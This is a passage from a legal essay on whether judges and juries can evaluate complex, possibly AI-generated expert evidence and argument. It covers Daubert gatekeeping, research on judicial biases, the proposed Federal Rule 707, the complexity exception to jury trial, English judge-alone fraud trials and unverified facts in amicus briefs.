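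Matching the debaters' skill doesn't help here, because the honest debater reaches the limit of their ability at the same point as the judge. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their debates, but a few lines of a story could usually settle those questions. They suggest that where the problem arises, judges should report low confidence or, at worst, decide for a side only when it has given positive proof.

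Courts already have a rule of that kind in the burden of proof, which means Ruth loses if the jurors are too confused to decide. If Halden's system can turn the dispute over smoking into a hundred-step argument that nobody in the courtroom can fault, jurors who admit they can't tell who is right must find for Halden. That would be the proper verdict under the rule even if Ruth's expert was right and her own system was as good as Halden's.

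## Judges as gatekeepers of expert evidence

Halden Chemical may be able to use the burden of proof before any juror hears the case. Its lawyers can ask the judge to exclude Ruth Dale's epidemiologist as unreliable. If the judge agrees, Ruth has no evidence that the solvent caused her cancer, and the judge will normally end the lawsuit without a trial. Judges have a duty to keep unreliable expert evidence from the jury, which lawyers call gatekeeping. Gatekeeping protects jurors from bad science only if judges can recognise it.

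### From general acceptance to reliability

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man accused of murder wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. A federal appeals court in Washington held that a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance" in its field, and that this one had not. Under the *Frye* test, a judge only has to find out what specialists think of a technique, not evaluate the science. But the test keeps out sound work that is too new for most specialists to know, and it lets in unsound methods if their own field accepts them. Forensic dentists accepted bitemark comparison for decades, although later scientific reviews found little support for it.

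The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in *Daubert*. Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug the mothers took for nausea in pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering some 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on laboratory and animal studies and on an unpublished reanalysis of the human studies. The Court held that trial judges must decide whether an expert's method is scientifically valid. It suggested asking whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has passed peer review, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it.

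The question about testing draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability, that a claim is scientific only if some observation could prove it wrong. For Ruth's epidemiologist, the judge might ask whether anyone has tried the correction for smoking on data where the true answer was known, and how often it found a danger that wasn't there. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with this part of the decision, wrote that he did not know what it meant for scientific status to depend on falsifiability, and suspected that some federal judges wouldn't either. He feared that judges would have to become amateur scientists.

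The case then returned to the appeals court, where Judge Alex Kozinski admitted in 1995 that he and his colleagues were "no match for any of the witnesses whose testimony we are reviewing". They excluded the families' experts again. Because the families had to show that Bendectin more likely than not caused the defects, the court required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk, the same threshold Ruth faces.

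Two later decisions widened the trial judge's power. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who smoked blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, and his experts cited studies of infant mice given enormous doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great, and that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion. Appeals courts can therefore uphold opposite decisions by two judges about the same expert. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping from scientists to every kind of expert, in a case about an analyst who blamed a tyre's failure on a manufacturing defect.

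Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the judge must find each of these more likely than not. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury, as if they affected only how much weight the testimony deserved.

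The stricter wording should keep out more weak science, but it also gives each side a reason to confuse the judge about the other's expert. A judge who can't tell whether an epidemiologist's correction for smoking is reliable can't find that it is more likely than not reliable, and should exclude the testimony. The rule applies equally to Halden's expert, but Ruth has the burden of proof, so she loses the case if the judge can't evaluate either expert and excludes both. Halden could therefore use its system's nine hundred criticisms in a motion asking the judge to exclude Ruth's expert, instead of presenting them to the jury.

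Some states, including New York, still use the *Frye* test. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, Cheng and Yoon (2005) used how often defendants moved lawsuits from state to federal courts to measure which test they preferred. They found no sign that a state's choice of test made a difference. Judges may apply both tests in much the same way, perhaps because they find it easier to ask what specialists accept than to evaluate a method.

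### Whether judges understand the test

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about *Daubert*. About nine in ten supported the gatekeeping role. Most could explain peer review and general acceptance, but only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. In his partial dissent in *Daubert*, Rehnquist had suspected only that some federal judges would not know what falsifiability meant.

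The judges answered without briefs or lawyers to help them, and a judge who can't define falsifiability may still notice that nobody has tested a method. The survey is also about 25 years old. Even so, judges who mainly understand peer review and general acceptance will tend to rely on other people's opinions of a method, much as they did under *Frye*.

In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) had Florida judges read about a sexual harassment lawsuit and decide whether to admit a psychologist's testimony about her own study. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws: no control group, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result, or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the participants. Some judges also read that a peer-reviewed journal had published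 the study. Neither the flaws nor the publication affected whether judges would admit the testimony.

However, only about one judge in six would have admitted the testimony. Judges who would have excluded this kind of psychology anyway had little room to penalise a flaw, so the result is weaker evidence about how they would treat an epidemiologist's testimony. It is more worrying that a sound study improved the chance of admission so little.

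The same research group later tested similar flaws on 248 people eligible for jury service, using a child sexual abuse case (McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez, 2009, *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?*). Participants rated the sound study above the one with no control group, but not above the studies with a confound or experimenter bias. Their ratings reflected one of the three flaws, while the judges' rulings reflected none. This doesn't show that jurors are better at spotting flaws, because rating a study's quality is a different task from deciding whether to admit it, but it makes it hard to assume that judges are better.

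Newer work points the same way. Chorn and Kovera (2019) varied the reliability and validity of a psychologist's evidence and showed it to judges, lawyers and mock jurors. As their title states, *Variations in Reliability and Validity Do Not Influence Judge, Attorney, and Mock Juror Decisions About Psychological Expert Evidence*. If lawyers also miss a flaw, they won't point it out to the judge.

Federal judges can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, published by the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies. Its chapters on statistics and epidemiology would help the judge in Ruth's case understand why smoking could distort a comparison and why a doubled risk matters. The fourth edition, published at the end of 2025, adds a guide to artificial intelligence. The guide explains how AI systems learn from data and how questions of accuracy and bias arise when a party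 offers AI output as evidence. It should help a judge question an expert who relied on a face-matching program, but it is less useful for evaluating a motion written by an AI system that can draw on more epidemiology than the manual's chapter contains.

### Judges' own mental shortcuts

Judges are also vulnerable to errors unrelated to science. The law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich have spent years asking different judges to decide different versions of the same short cases. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), they tested 167 federal magistrate judges at a conference.

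One case tested anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates towards itself. The judges had to set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half of them first ruled on the defendant's motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, then the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The motion had no merit, and nearly all of these judges rejected it. Yet they awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who had seen no motion. The motion lowered the average award by 29 percent, presumably by exposing the judges to a low number.

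Another case tested the judges on the reasoning behind the prosecutor's fallacy. A barrel fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secured barrels carelessly once in 1,000 times. A carelessly secured barrel had a 90 percent chance of falling, compared with 1 percent for a properly secured one. The judges had to estimate the chance that carelessness caused the accident. Of 100,000 barrels, 100 would be carelessly secured, and 90 of those would fall. Of the 99,900 properly secured barrels, 999 would fall. The chance is therefore 90 in 1,089, or about 8 percent.

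The judges chose among four ranges. About 41 percent correctly chose the lowest, 0 to 25 percent, and about 40 percent chose the highest, 76 to 100 percent. Most of the second group probably committed the fallacy by treating the 90 percent figure as the answer. The judges did better than random guessing, which would have put a quarter of them in the right range, but many already believed what a lawyer relying on the fallacy would have argued.

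More than half of the judges thought that appeals courts overturned their decisions less often than those of at least three-quarters of their colleagues. A judge this confident may not look for help with an unfamiliar argument, and even a cautious judge may not know that help is necessary.

Judges keep improper information from jurors because jurors are thought to be unable to disregard it. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found that judges often couldn't disregard it either. Their decisions were influenced by demands made in settlement talks, a privileged conversation between a lawyer and client, and an alleged rape victim's sexual history. But the judges did disregard a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. Judges may be better at disregarding information when the law gives them a familiar and definite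 reason to.

Landsman and Rakos (1994) gave judges and jurors a product liability case in an experiment reported in *A Preliminary Inquiry into the Effect of Potentially Biasing Information on Judges and Jurors in Civil Litigation*. Inadmissible information influenced the judges about as much as the jurors.

In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), Guthrie and his colleagues gave 252 Florida trial judges three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer too quickly that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, almost exactly the 1.24 that the test's inventor found in more than 3,000 people, most of them university students. The puzzles don't measure legal judgment, but a fluent advocate can exploit the tendency to accept the first plausible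 answer.

Judges have advantages over jurors that these experiments removed. They can reread the reports, question the experts at a hearing, take a week to think, and sometimes appoint their own expert. They usually explain their rulings, and writing the explanation may help them notice a mistake. Most of these advantages depend on having time, and a motion with nine hundred technical points would quickly use it up.

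### Proposed Rule 707 on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts, but a party can offer a computer program's output without an expert witness. Suppose Halden asks an AI system to read every study of the solvent and estimate the chance that it caused Ruth's cancer. The system answers 12 percent, and an office assistant testifies that she typed in the question and printed the reply. An epidemiologist offering the same estimate would have to satisfy Rule 702, but the office assistant offers no opinion, and nobody can cross-examine the program.

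Furman's committee proposed Rule 707 to prevent this kind of evasion. The version it published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if a witness giving the same conclusion would have had to meet them, but it exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee had voted 8 to 1 to publish it, with the Justice Department opposed, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

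By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, argued that the word "machine", read literally, would cover an ordinary computer printout (WLF, 2026). Trial lawyers worried about location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others objected that the rule would require experts whom poorer parties could not afford.

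Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right, because under existing law a party may have to show only that a process produces an accurate result. This is an authenticity requirement, which judges can apply much less strictly than Rule 702. The committee does not want judges to evaluate AI evidence that way, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

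The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for instruments. It requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, a party could rely on other proof, such as studies showing a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the explanatory note advises judges to exclude the result in most cases, unless an expert can describe how the system was trained and validation studies show that it seldom errs.

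That standard would be difficult for the 12 percent estimate to meet. Halden would need to show that the system had given accurate estimates in similar cases, but nobody knows the true answer to most questions about what caused one person's cancer. If the judge admitted the estimate, though, Halden could present it to the jury without an expert. The note concedes that the opponent may find AI output harder to attack than a witness, and suggests warning jurors not to assume that the output is reliable.

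The committee did not publish the redraft. Furman reports that it wanted to hear from technical experts first, partly to learn whether the courts need the rule at all. In September, a report to the Judicial Conference (2026), the federal courts' policymaking body, listed Rule 707 only as under continued consideration. Experts who met the committee on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The redraft's definition may not solve this problem, because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people set, which includes many spreadsheets.

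In early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. No version of Rule 707 was then in force. In May, Furman had told the committee that a rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, a Rule 707 published in the summer of 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

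Delay is easier to defend for a related proposal on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or documents that look genuine. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 reported dealing with a deepfake challenge. The committee has nevertheless drafted a rule in case the problem grows. Once the opponent produced evidence of fabrication, the party offering an item would have to prove that it is more likely than not genuine. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases, so delay does more harm for that kind of evidence.

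### Arguments that pass no reliability test

Neither draft covers what lawyers say. The protections depend on the form in which a claim reaches the jury:

| What reaches the jury | Test now | Test under the 2026 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion, with or without help from AI | Rule 702 | Rule 702 |
| AI output without an expert | Authenticity, and perhaps Rule 702 | Rule 707, usually with an expert to satisfy the judge |
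| A recording that the other side calls a deepfake | Whether a reasonable juror could find it genuine | Whether the judge finds it more likely than not genuine, if there is evidence of fabrication |
| A closing argument or cross-examination written by AI | No reliability test | No reliability test |

Judges do control lawyers' arguments in other ways. A lawyer can't rely on facts that are not in evidence, and Furman cites a case in which a federal court in New York set aside a verdict because a defence lawyer had baselessly claimed that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". But this rule doesn't stop a lawyer from drawing a bad inference from facts that are in evidence. In the Delaware experiment, the prosecutor made his mistaken claim about heteroplasmy in a closing argument, so no judge screened it before the jury heard it. If an expert had made the same claim, the defence could have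 asked the judge to exclude it as an unreliable application of the science.

This lets analysis that could not pass Rule 702 enter the trial through the lawyer. If the judge excludes the 12 percent estimate, Halden's lawyer can still use the reasoning behind it to cross-examine Ruth's epidemiologist. The lawyer can ask whether one study failed to measure smoking, whether another had too few patients, and whether a third relied on people's memories. The questions may each be fair, but their order and emphasis, and the conclusion the lawyer draws from them at the end, would come from a system that no court had evaluated.

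Federal civil courts come closest to testing argument in their rules for written filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have support, and that its factual claims have evidence or are likely to. Baker Botts reports that the committee responsible for those rules was due to consider a special certification for AI in October 2026, and that its agenda materials recommended against one because judges already had the tools they needed. Rule 11 should deter invented cases and baseless allegations, but it does little about statistical errors that the signing lawyer cannot see.

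There are good reasons not to extend gatekeeping to arguments. Judges would have to decide whether each side's reasoning was sound before the jury heard it, which is largely the jury's job. In criminal cases, silencing the defence could also violate the right to make a closing argument, which the Supreme Court protected in *Herring*. Judges also could not test arguments they did not understand, and those are the arguments that cause the most concern.

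As a narrower step, judges could use their existing powers to treat a technical inference as a fact outside the evidence if no witness has defended it, and require the lawyer to put it to an expert before using it in closing. Halden's lawyer would have to ask an epidemiologist under oath whether the flaws in the three studies undermine the result, and Ruth's lawyers could question the answer. The judge would still have to notice that the inference was technical, and a skilled advocate can make it sound like common sense.

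## Taking complex cases away from juries

Judges don't test a lawyer's reasoning before the jury hears it, but a judge who doubts that jurors could follow a case might try the case without a jury. The Constitution guarantees a jury in most American lawsuits for money, so this would need a special rule, and lawyers call the proposed rule the complexity exception. Several trial judges applied it in the 1970s, and then two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about it within about a year of each other.

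### The test of 1791

The Seventh Amendment, adopted in 1791, preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars. In England at that time, the courts of common law used juries and usually awarded damages. The Lord Chancellor's court, which applied a separate body of rules called equity, decided cases without a jury and gave other remedies, such as ordering someone to stop doing something. American judges therefore ask which kind of court would have heard a dispute in 1791. If Congress created the claim later, they compare it with the most similar claim from that time and consider the remedy the plaintiff wants. Ruth Dale wants damages for an injury, so she can have a jury, no matter how difficult the epidemiology is.

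The Supreme Court complicated this test in *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970). Shareholders had sued an investment company's directors and brokers on the company's behalf, a kind of suit that only courts of equity used to hear. The Court allowed a jury on any issue for which the company itself could have had one. In a footnote, it listed three considerations for deciding whether an issue belongs to common law: past custom, the remedy, and "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". It did not apply the third to the case. *The Right to Trial by Jury in Complex Civil Litigation*, an article opposed to the exception, notes the irony that trial judges cited a decision expanding the right to a jury as authority for refusing one.

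One of those judges had just presided over an antitrust case against IBM in which the jurors heard five months of evidence and were deadlocked after nineteen days of deliberation. The judge asked the foreman whether a jury should hear such a case. The foreman said that it could if the jurors were computer technicians, lawyers and economists, but that he and his fellow jurors knew nothing about those subjects. The judge dismissed the jury, ruled for IBM, and ordered that any retrial take place without jurors. The other judges who refused juries did so before trial, because they predicted that jurors would be confused.

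### Two appeals

U.S. Financial was a property company that grew quickly in the 1960s and collapsed in 1973. Investors sued its insiders, accountants, lawyers and underwriters. The federal judge in charge of the combined lawsuits cancelled every demand for a jury without being asked. He reasoned that equity takes cases for which the common law has no adequate remedy, that a trial before jurors who can't follow the evidence is not an adequate remedy, and that a complex case therefore belongs to equity. He expected the trial to last at least two years and the fact-finder to read more than 100,000 pages, or about 200 every working day.

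In *In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the trial judge's decision by two votes to one. The majority thought it unlikely that the Supreme Court would abandon almost two centuries of interpretation in a footnote to *Ross*, and noted that the Court had decided at least five Seventh Amendment cases since then without considering jurors' abilities. It also doubted that anyone could separate the cases that were too complex for a jury from those that weren't. If accounting evidence made a case too complex, most tax cases would qualify, and if engineering evidence did, so would cases about air crashes and defective products. The dissenting judge predicted "judicial chaos" if a jury tried the case.

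The other appeal came from a lawsuit by two American television manufacturers, Zenith and National Union Electric. They accused Japanese companies of conspiring for some thirty years to destroy the American industry by selling televisions in the United States at artificially low prices. Fourteen of the 24 defendants asked for a trial without a jury. Judge Edward Becker of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania refused in *Zenith Radio Corp. v. Matsushita Elec. Indus. Co.* (1979), and the defendants appealed.

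The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, set his order aside in *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980), again by two votes to one. It agreed with the Ninth Circuit that history and the *Ross* footnote did not settle the matter. But the Fifth Amendment guarantees due process, meaning fair procedure, before a court takes anyone's property. The majority reasoned that due process requires a decision based on the evidence and the law, which jurors cannot provide if they understand neither. In its view, the Fifth Amendment therefore conflicts with the Seventh Amendment right to a jury in such a case. The majority thought an irrational verdict would harm a litigant more than a trial without a jury, since equity and maritime courts had always decided cases without juries.

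| | Ninth Circuit | Third Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected trial | At least two years | One year |
| Documents | More than 100,000 pages to read | Millions produced, plus over 100,000 pages of depositions |
| Comparison with old equity cases | Rejected | Rejected |
| *Ross* footnote | Creates no new test | Leaves the question open |
| Due process | Assumes a right to a competent fact-finder and holds that juries are competent | Overrides the right to a jury if jurors could not decide rationally |
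| Result | Jury trial restored | Trial judge told to assess how complex the case was |

Under the Third Circuit's rule, a judge may refuse a jury only when the case is too complex for jurors to decide rationally with a reasonable understanding of the evidence and the law. It isn't enough that a judge would do better. The trial judge must first try to simplify the case, for example by separating the claims, and must make explicit findings. The judge measures complexity by the size of the case (the length of the trial, the amount of evidence and the number of issues), the difficulty of its concepts, and how hard it is to separate the issues. Expert testimony suggests that the concepts are difficult, and several disputes about a single transaction suggest that the issues are hard to separate.

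Judge John Gibbons, who dissented, accepted that the case was complex but thought the courts had made it so. Modern rules let plaintiffs combine many claims against many defendants, and Becker had joined two large lawsuits for trial. The Seventh Amendment doesn't require this, so Gibbons would have split the case and used several juries, even if that was inefficient. He also feared that trial judges would refuse juries partly because of their own sympathies in the case, and that appeals courts would rarely order a second long trial to correct a mistake.

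### A jury of ploughmen

The defendants argued from history that English chancellors had taken difficult cases away from juries, so the amendment preserved no right to a jury in such cases. Their best example was *Clench v. Tomley* (1603), a quarrel over land that Tomley had held for fifty years. The evidence was old account books and the testimony of witnesses recalling events sixty years earlier. The Chancellor blocked a jury trial because the court could judge books and deeds better than "a jury of ploughmen".

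The historians who studied the records of the case worked for the litigants. The legal historian Morris Arnold wrote for Zenith and National Union Electric, and argued that complexity had not been a ground for avoiding a jury. IBM, which was contesting the same question in its own lawsuits, commissioned research from the retired English judge Lord Devlin and from a team that included Nicholas Le Poidevin. Le Poidevin and James Campbell, the lawyer who argued IBM's position before the Third Circuit, published a reply to Arnold, and Arnold responded in print.

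Devlin argued, without depending on a precedent, that the Chancellor of 1791 controlled the boundary between law and equity, knew the limits of juries, and would have taken over a modern antitrust case if he had met one. The Third Circuit declined to decide a case by guessing what an eighteenth-century official would have done. It thought *Clench* too obscure to rely on, since later chancery decisions and the main treatises on equity seemed never to have cited it. The court said it had not seen the records of that case and could not tell whose reading of them was better. Arnold's side had the stronger argument, because the defendants needed to show an established practice and produced only one doubtful case. But the judges, like Ruth's jurors, faced qualified experts who disagreed, in this case about evidence the judges had not examined. They avoided having to choose between the experts only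 because they could decide the appeal on another ground.

### One judge or twelve jurors

Taking a case from a jury helps only if the judge understands it better than the jury would. Becker thought that twelve people with varied experience were at least as perceptive as one judge, and that lawyers explain themselves more clearly to jurors than to judges. The Ninth Circuit observed that judges generally know no more about computers or economics than the average juror.

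The Third Circuit replied that judges have other advantages. A year-long trial doesn't disrupt a judge's life as it does a juror's, and it tends to keep the best-qualified professionals off the jury. Judges know how lawsuits work, can question experts, must write down their findings, and can reopen the trial if they become confused while deciding. They have to understand the case anyway, because they rule on what evidence to admit and whether there is enough of it for a jury to consider.

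Part of this dispute is arithmetic. If a share *p* of the population can follow an argument, the chance that at least one of twelve randomly chosen jurors can follow it is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹². The table below uses invented shares and assumes that the judge is no more likely than anyone else to follow the argument.

| People who can follow the argument | Chance that the judge can | Chance that at least one of twelve jurors can |
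|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 93% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.12% |

A jury has a large advantage over a single judge when an argument is moderately difficult, provided the lawyers haven't struck the juror who understands it and she can explain it to the others. When an argument is extremely difficult, twelve people are still about twelve times as likely as one to include someone who understands it, but both chances are close to zero. Studying the subject for months would improve a judge's odds, which this comparison doesn't account for.

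Research on real trials doesn't support the Third Circuit's assumption that judges can handle cases that jurors can't, since the two disagree no more often in complicated trials than in simple ones. Judges tested on statistics and flawed studies also made many of the errors that jurors make. The Third Circuit conceded that a case might be too complex even for a judge. It said such a case would challenge "the basic capacity of our system of civil litigation" and put off the problem until one arose. Superhuman advocacy could produce such cases.

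### What became of the exception

The television case never reached a jury. Becker ruled for the defendants on summary judgment, which a judge may grant when the evidence could not reasonably support a verdict for the other side. The Third Circuit reversed most of that ruling in 1983, but the Supreme Court sided with the defendants 5–4 in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986). The majority doubted that companies would conspire to lose money for two decades in the hope of a monopoly they had still not achieved. It held that plaintiffs whose theory makes little economic sense need more persuasive evidence to reach a jury. The Third Circuit then upheld the judgment for the defendants.

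The defendants therefore avoided a jury without proving that the case was too complex for one, because a judge who finds a theory implausible can end a lawsuit. Halden Chemical could try the same route against Ruth. Its system would then have to convince only one judge, though an appeals court would examine the written record afresh.

The debate had meanwhile spread to patents, according to *Juries in Complex Intellectual Property Cases* (1994). In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), a jury found that a competitor had infringed a patent on a system for tracking clothes at a dry cleaner's, but the trial judge overruled it because he read a key word in the patent differently. The Supreme Court held unanimously that judges, not juries, decide what a patent's claims mean. It found no clear answer in the practice of 1791, so it also considered who was likely to do the job better, and concluded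 that judges are better trained to interpret written documents. Jurors still decide whether a product infringes the patent, however technical the evidence. *Markman* therefore gives some weight to jurors' abilities when historical practice is unclear, but only in assigning one type of question to judge or jury. It doesn't let a judge take a whole case from the jury because it is difficult.

The Supreme Court has never adopted a general complexity exception. In another footnote, in *Granfinanciera v. Nordberg* (1989), it explained that the phrase from *Ross* referred to disputes that Congress assigns to agencies or specialised courts. That removed most of the support for the exception that trial judges of the 1970s had found in *Ross*. The Third Circuit's due process argument does not depend on the *Ross* footnote, and *A Rationale for an Exception to the Seventh Amendment Right* (Loo, 1981)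 defended an exception on that basis. The 1980 decision apparently still binds federal trial judges in the Third Circuit's three states, but they seem to have rarely used it.

### Fraud trials in England

England has no constitutional guarantee of jury trial. Its civil juries had almost disappeared by the time of the American appeals, though the Ninth Circuit attributed this mainly to a shortage of men in the First World War and cost-cutting in the Depression, not to doubts about jurors' competence. The English debate about competence has been about fraud trials. In 1986 a committee under Lord Roskill recommended replacing the jury in complex fraud cases with a judge and two lay members with relevant expertise. One committee member, Walter Merricks, dissented, and the government did not adopt the proposal.

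Parliament later included a complexity exception in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. It would have let prosecutors in serious or complex fraud cases ask for a trial without a jury if the trial's length or complexity would make it too burdensome for jurors. The provision could not take effect until both Houses approved it in a further vote. They never did, and Parliament repealed it in 2012.

In 2025 the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson reviewed the criminal courts and again recommended that judges try serious and complex frauds alone. The government's Courts and Tribunals Bill went much further. It would have given a judge sitting alone most Crown Court cases with a likely sentence of three years or less, according to the Criminal Bar Association's *The CBAs Nutshell Guide to the Courts and Tribunals Bill 2026* (2026). A separate clause covered complex or lengthy cases. The main purpose was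 to reduce the backlog of cases, which LBC's *Government scraps controversial plans to curb jury trials* put at 80,829 at the end of June 2026. Parliament's Justice Committee concluded that ministers should have offered firmer evidence that the change would save time.

On 4 October 2026 the new Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, dropped the wider plan but kept judge-alone trials for technical and lengthy fraud and financial offences. The Ministry of Justice justified this in *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) as a way to spare jurors the "personal and financial burdens" of months-long trials. MPs passed the amended Bill on 13 October and it entered the House of Lords the next day, according to the ministry's *Thousands step forward in record magistrate recruitment drive*. The fraud plan was still a proposal in mid-November.

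The main argument for the English proposal is therefore now about delay, not whether jurors can understand fraud. *Will removing juries speed up fraud trials?* (Belton, 2026) argues that the question is whether trials without juries would reduce delay, rather than who understands financial evidence better. *Complex Fraud Trials without Juries?* (Herd and Vickers, 2026) objects that the government has offered no evidence that they would. A jury would not reassure opponents of judge-alone trial if jurors really couldn't follow the evidence, but ministers have mostly avoided claiming that they can't.

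The legal journalist Rozenberg reports that ministers regard a judge-alone trial as the same as a jury trial, except that the judge must give a reasoned judgment. That exception could matter a great deal with AI advocates, because a judge who accepts a fallacy about probabilities will probably repeat it in the judgment, where the losing side's lawyers can find it and an appeal court can correct it. A jury gives no reasons, so the same error would stay hidden.

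### Complexity made to order

AI advocacy would make the Third Circuit's premise more plausible, because lawyers could more often present jurors with arguments they can't assess. Whether a judge would do better depends on why the jurors can't assess them. If there are too many arguments, a judge has the advantage of being able to spend months on the nine hundred criticisms of Ruth's evidence. But the judge could also limit the number of criticisms and keep the jury. If a single objection is too difficult for the jurors, the judge probably won't understand it either, and the exception would take away Ruth's jury without giving her a more competent decision-maker.

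The Third Circuit's measures of complexity also depend partly on what the lawyers choose to produce. In the television case, the defendants drafted sample jury questions to show how hard the jury's task would be. They wanted 23 sub-questions for each pairing of the 24 defendants with 108 other companies, and estimated more than 15,000 questions for every type of product. The plaintiffs called the case large but not complex, and proposed asking simply whether each defendant had joined an unlawful conspiracy. Becker was sceptical of both versions. An AI system could make the larger version harder to dismiss by finding evidence and an arguable point of law for each of the 15,000 questions. It could do the same for Halden at little cost. Every extra expert, exhibit and disputed issue would count towards taking the case from the jury.

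Halden might want a judge to decide the case even though Ruth has the burden of proof and confused jurors are supposed to find against her. The Japanese companies had the same protection and still wanted a judge. They feared an erratic verdict and complained that National Union Electric's lawyers had made remarks prejudicial to Japanese people, a charge the Third Circuit found well documented. Jurors who can't follow the epidemiology may likewise decide out of sympathy for a woman with cancer.

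English prosecutors could have a similar opportunity. Under the version of the fraud clause recorded in the Public Bill Committee's *Clause 4* (2026), a complex or lengthy case was eligible for trial by a judge alone if at least one of the charges was a listed offence. Kieran Mullan, the opposition spokesman, proposed requiring every offence to be on the list. Without such a change, a prosecutor who preferred a judge could add a listed financial offence to the other charges in a complex or lengthy case.

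American judges already have most of what they need to prevent such tactics. The Third Circuit's decision requires them to try to simplify a case before refusing a jury, so a judge could order Halden to choose its ten best criticisms and then ask whether jurors could follow those. The judge could also ignore any complexity added by the party that wants to avoid the jury. The Third Circuit did not adopt that rule, but it said in another context that it would be "most irrational" to let antitrust defendants escape liability by making their illegal activities too difficult for a jury. It also cited its 1967 decision in *Citron v. Arco*, which held that a plaintiff had been denied due process because repeated interruptions of the plaintiff's evidence left the jury unable to understand difficult parts of the case. Ruth could rely on *Citron* to argue that if Halden's criticisms make her case incomprehensible,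 the judge should restrict the criticisms and let her keep the jury.

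## Unverified facts in Supreme Court briefs

The US Supreme Court sometimes relies on facts that nobody has questioned, whereas a judge who tries a complex case without a jury hears each side question the other's experts. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), a copyright case, the majority stated that American libraries hold at least 200 million books published abroad. No witness had testified to that number. It came from an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. The lawyers who wrote the brief had found the number in a blog post.

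### How a fact reaches an opinion without a trial

Juries decide facts about the parties, such as how much solvent reached Ruth Dale's well. Courts also base legal rules on general facts about the world, such as whether violent video games harm children. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis named these "legislative facts" in 1942. Allison Orr Larsen, a law professor, has studied how the justices find them for more than a decade. Larsen (2021) explains in *Testimony of Professor Allison Orr Larsen* that the federal evidence rule on facts judges may accept without proof has excluded legislative facts since 1972. Experts can testify about these facts at trial but don't have to, and the justices need not defer to the trial judge's findings on them.

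In 1908 Louis Brandeis, a future justice, showed lawyers how to use this freedom. He defended an Oregon law that limited women's working hours with two pages of legal argument and 102 pages of evidence about the dangers of long hours. He filed his brief for a party, so his opponents could answer it. Most new evidence now arrives long after the trial, in amicus briefs that are due seven days after the brief of the side they support. The opposing party has to respond within its own word limit, and a lawyer who attacks a doubtful statistic in one brief out of a hundred risks drawing the justices' attention to it.

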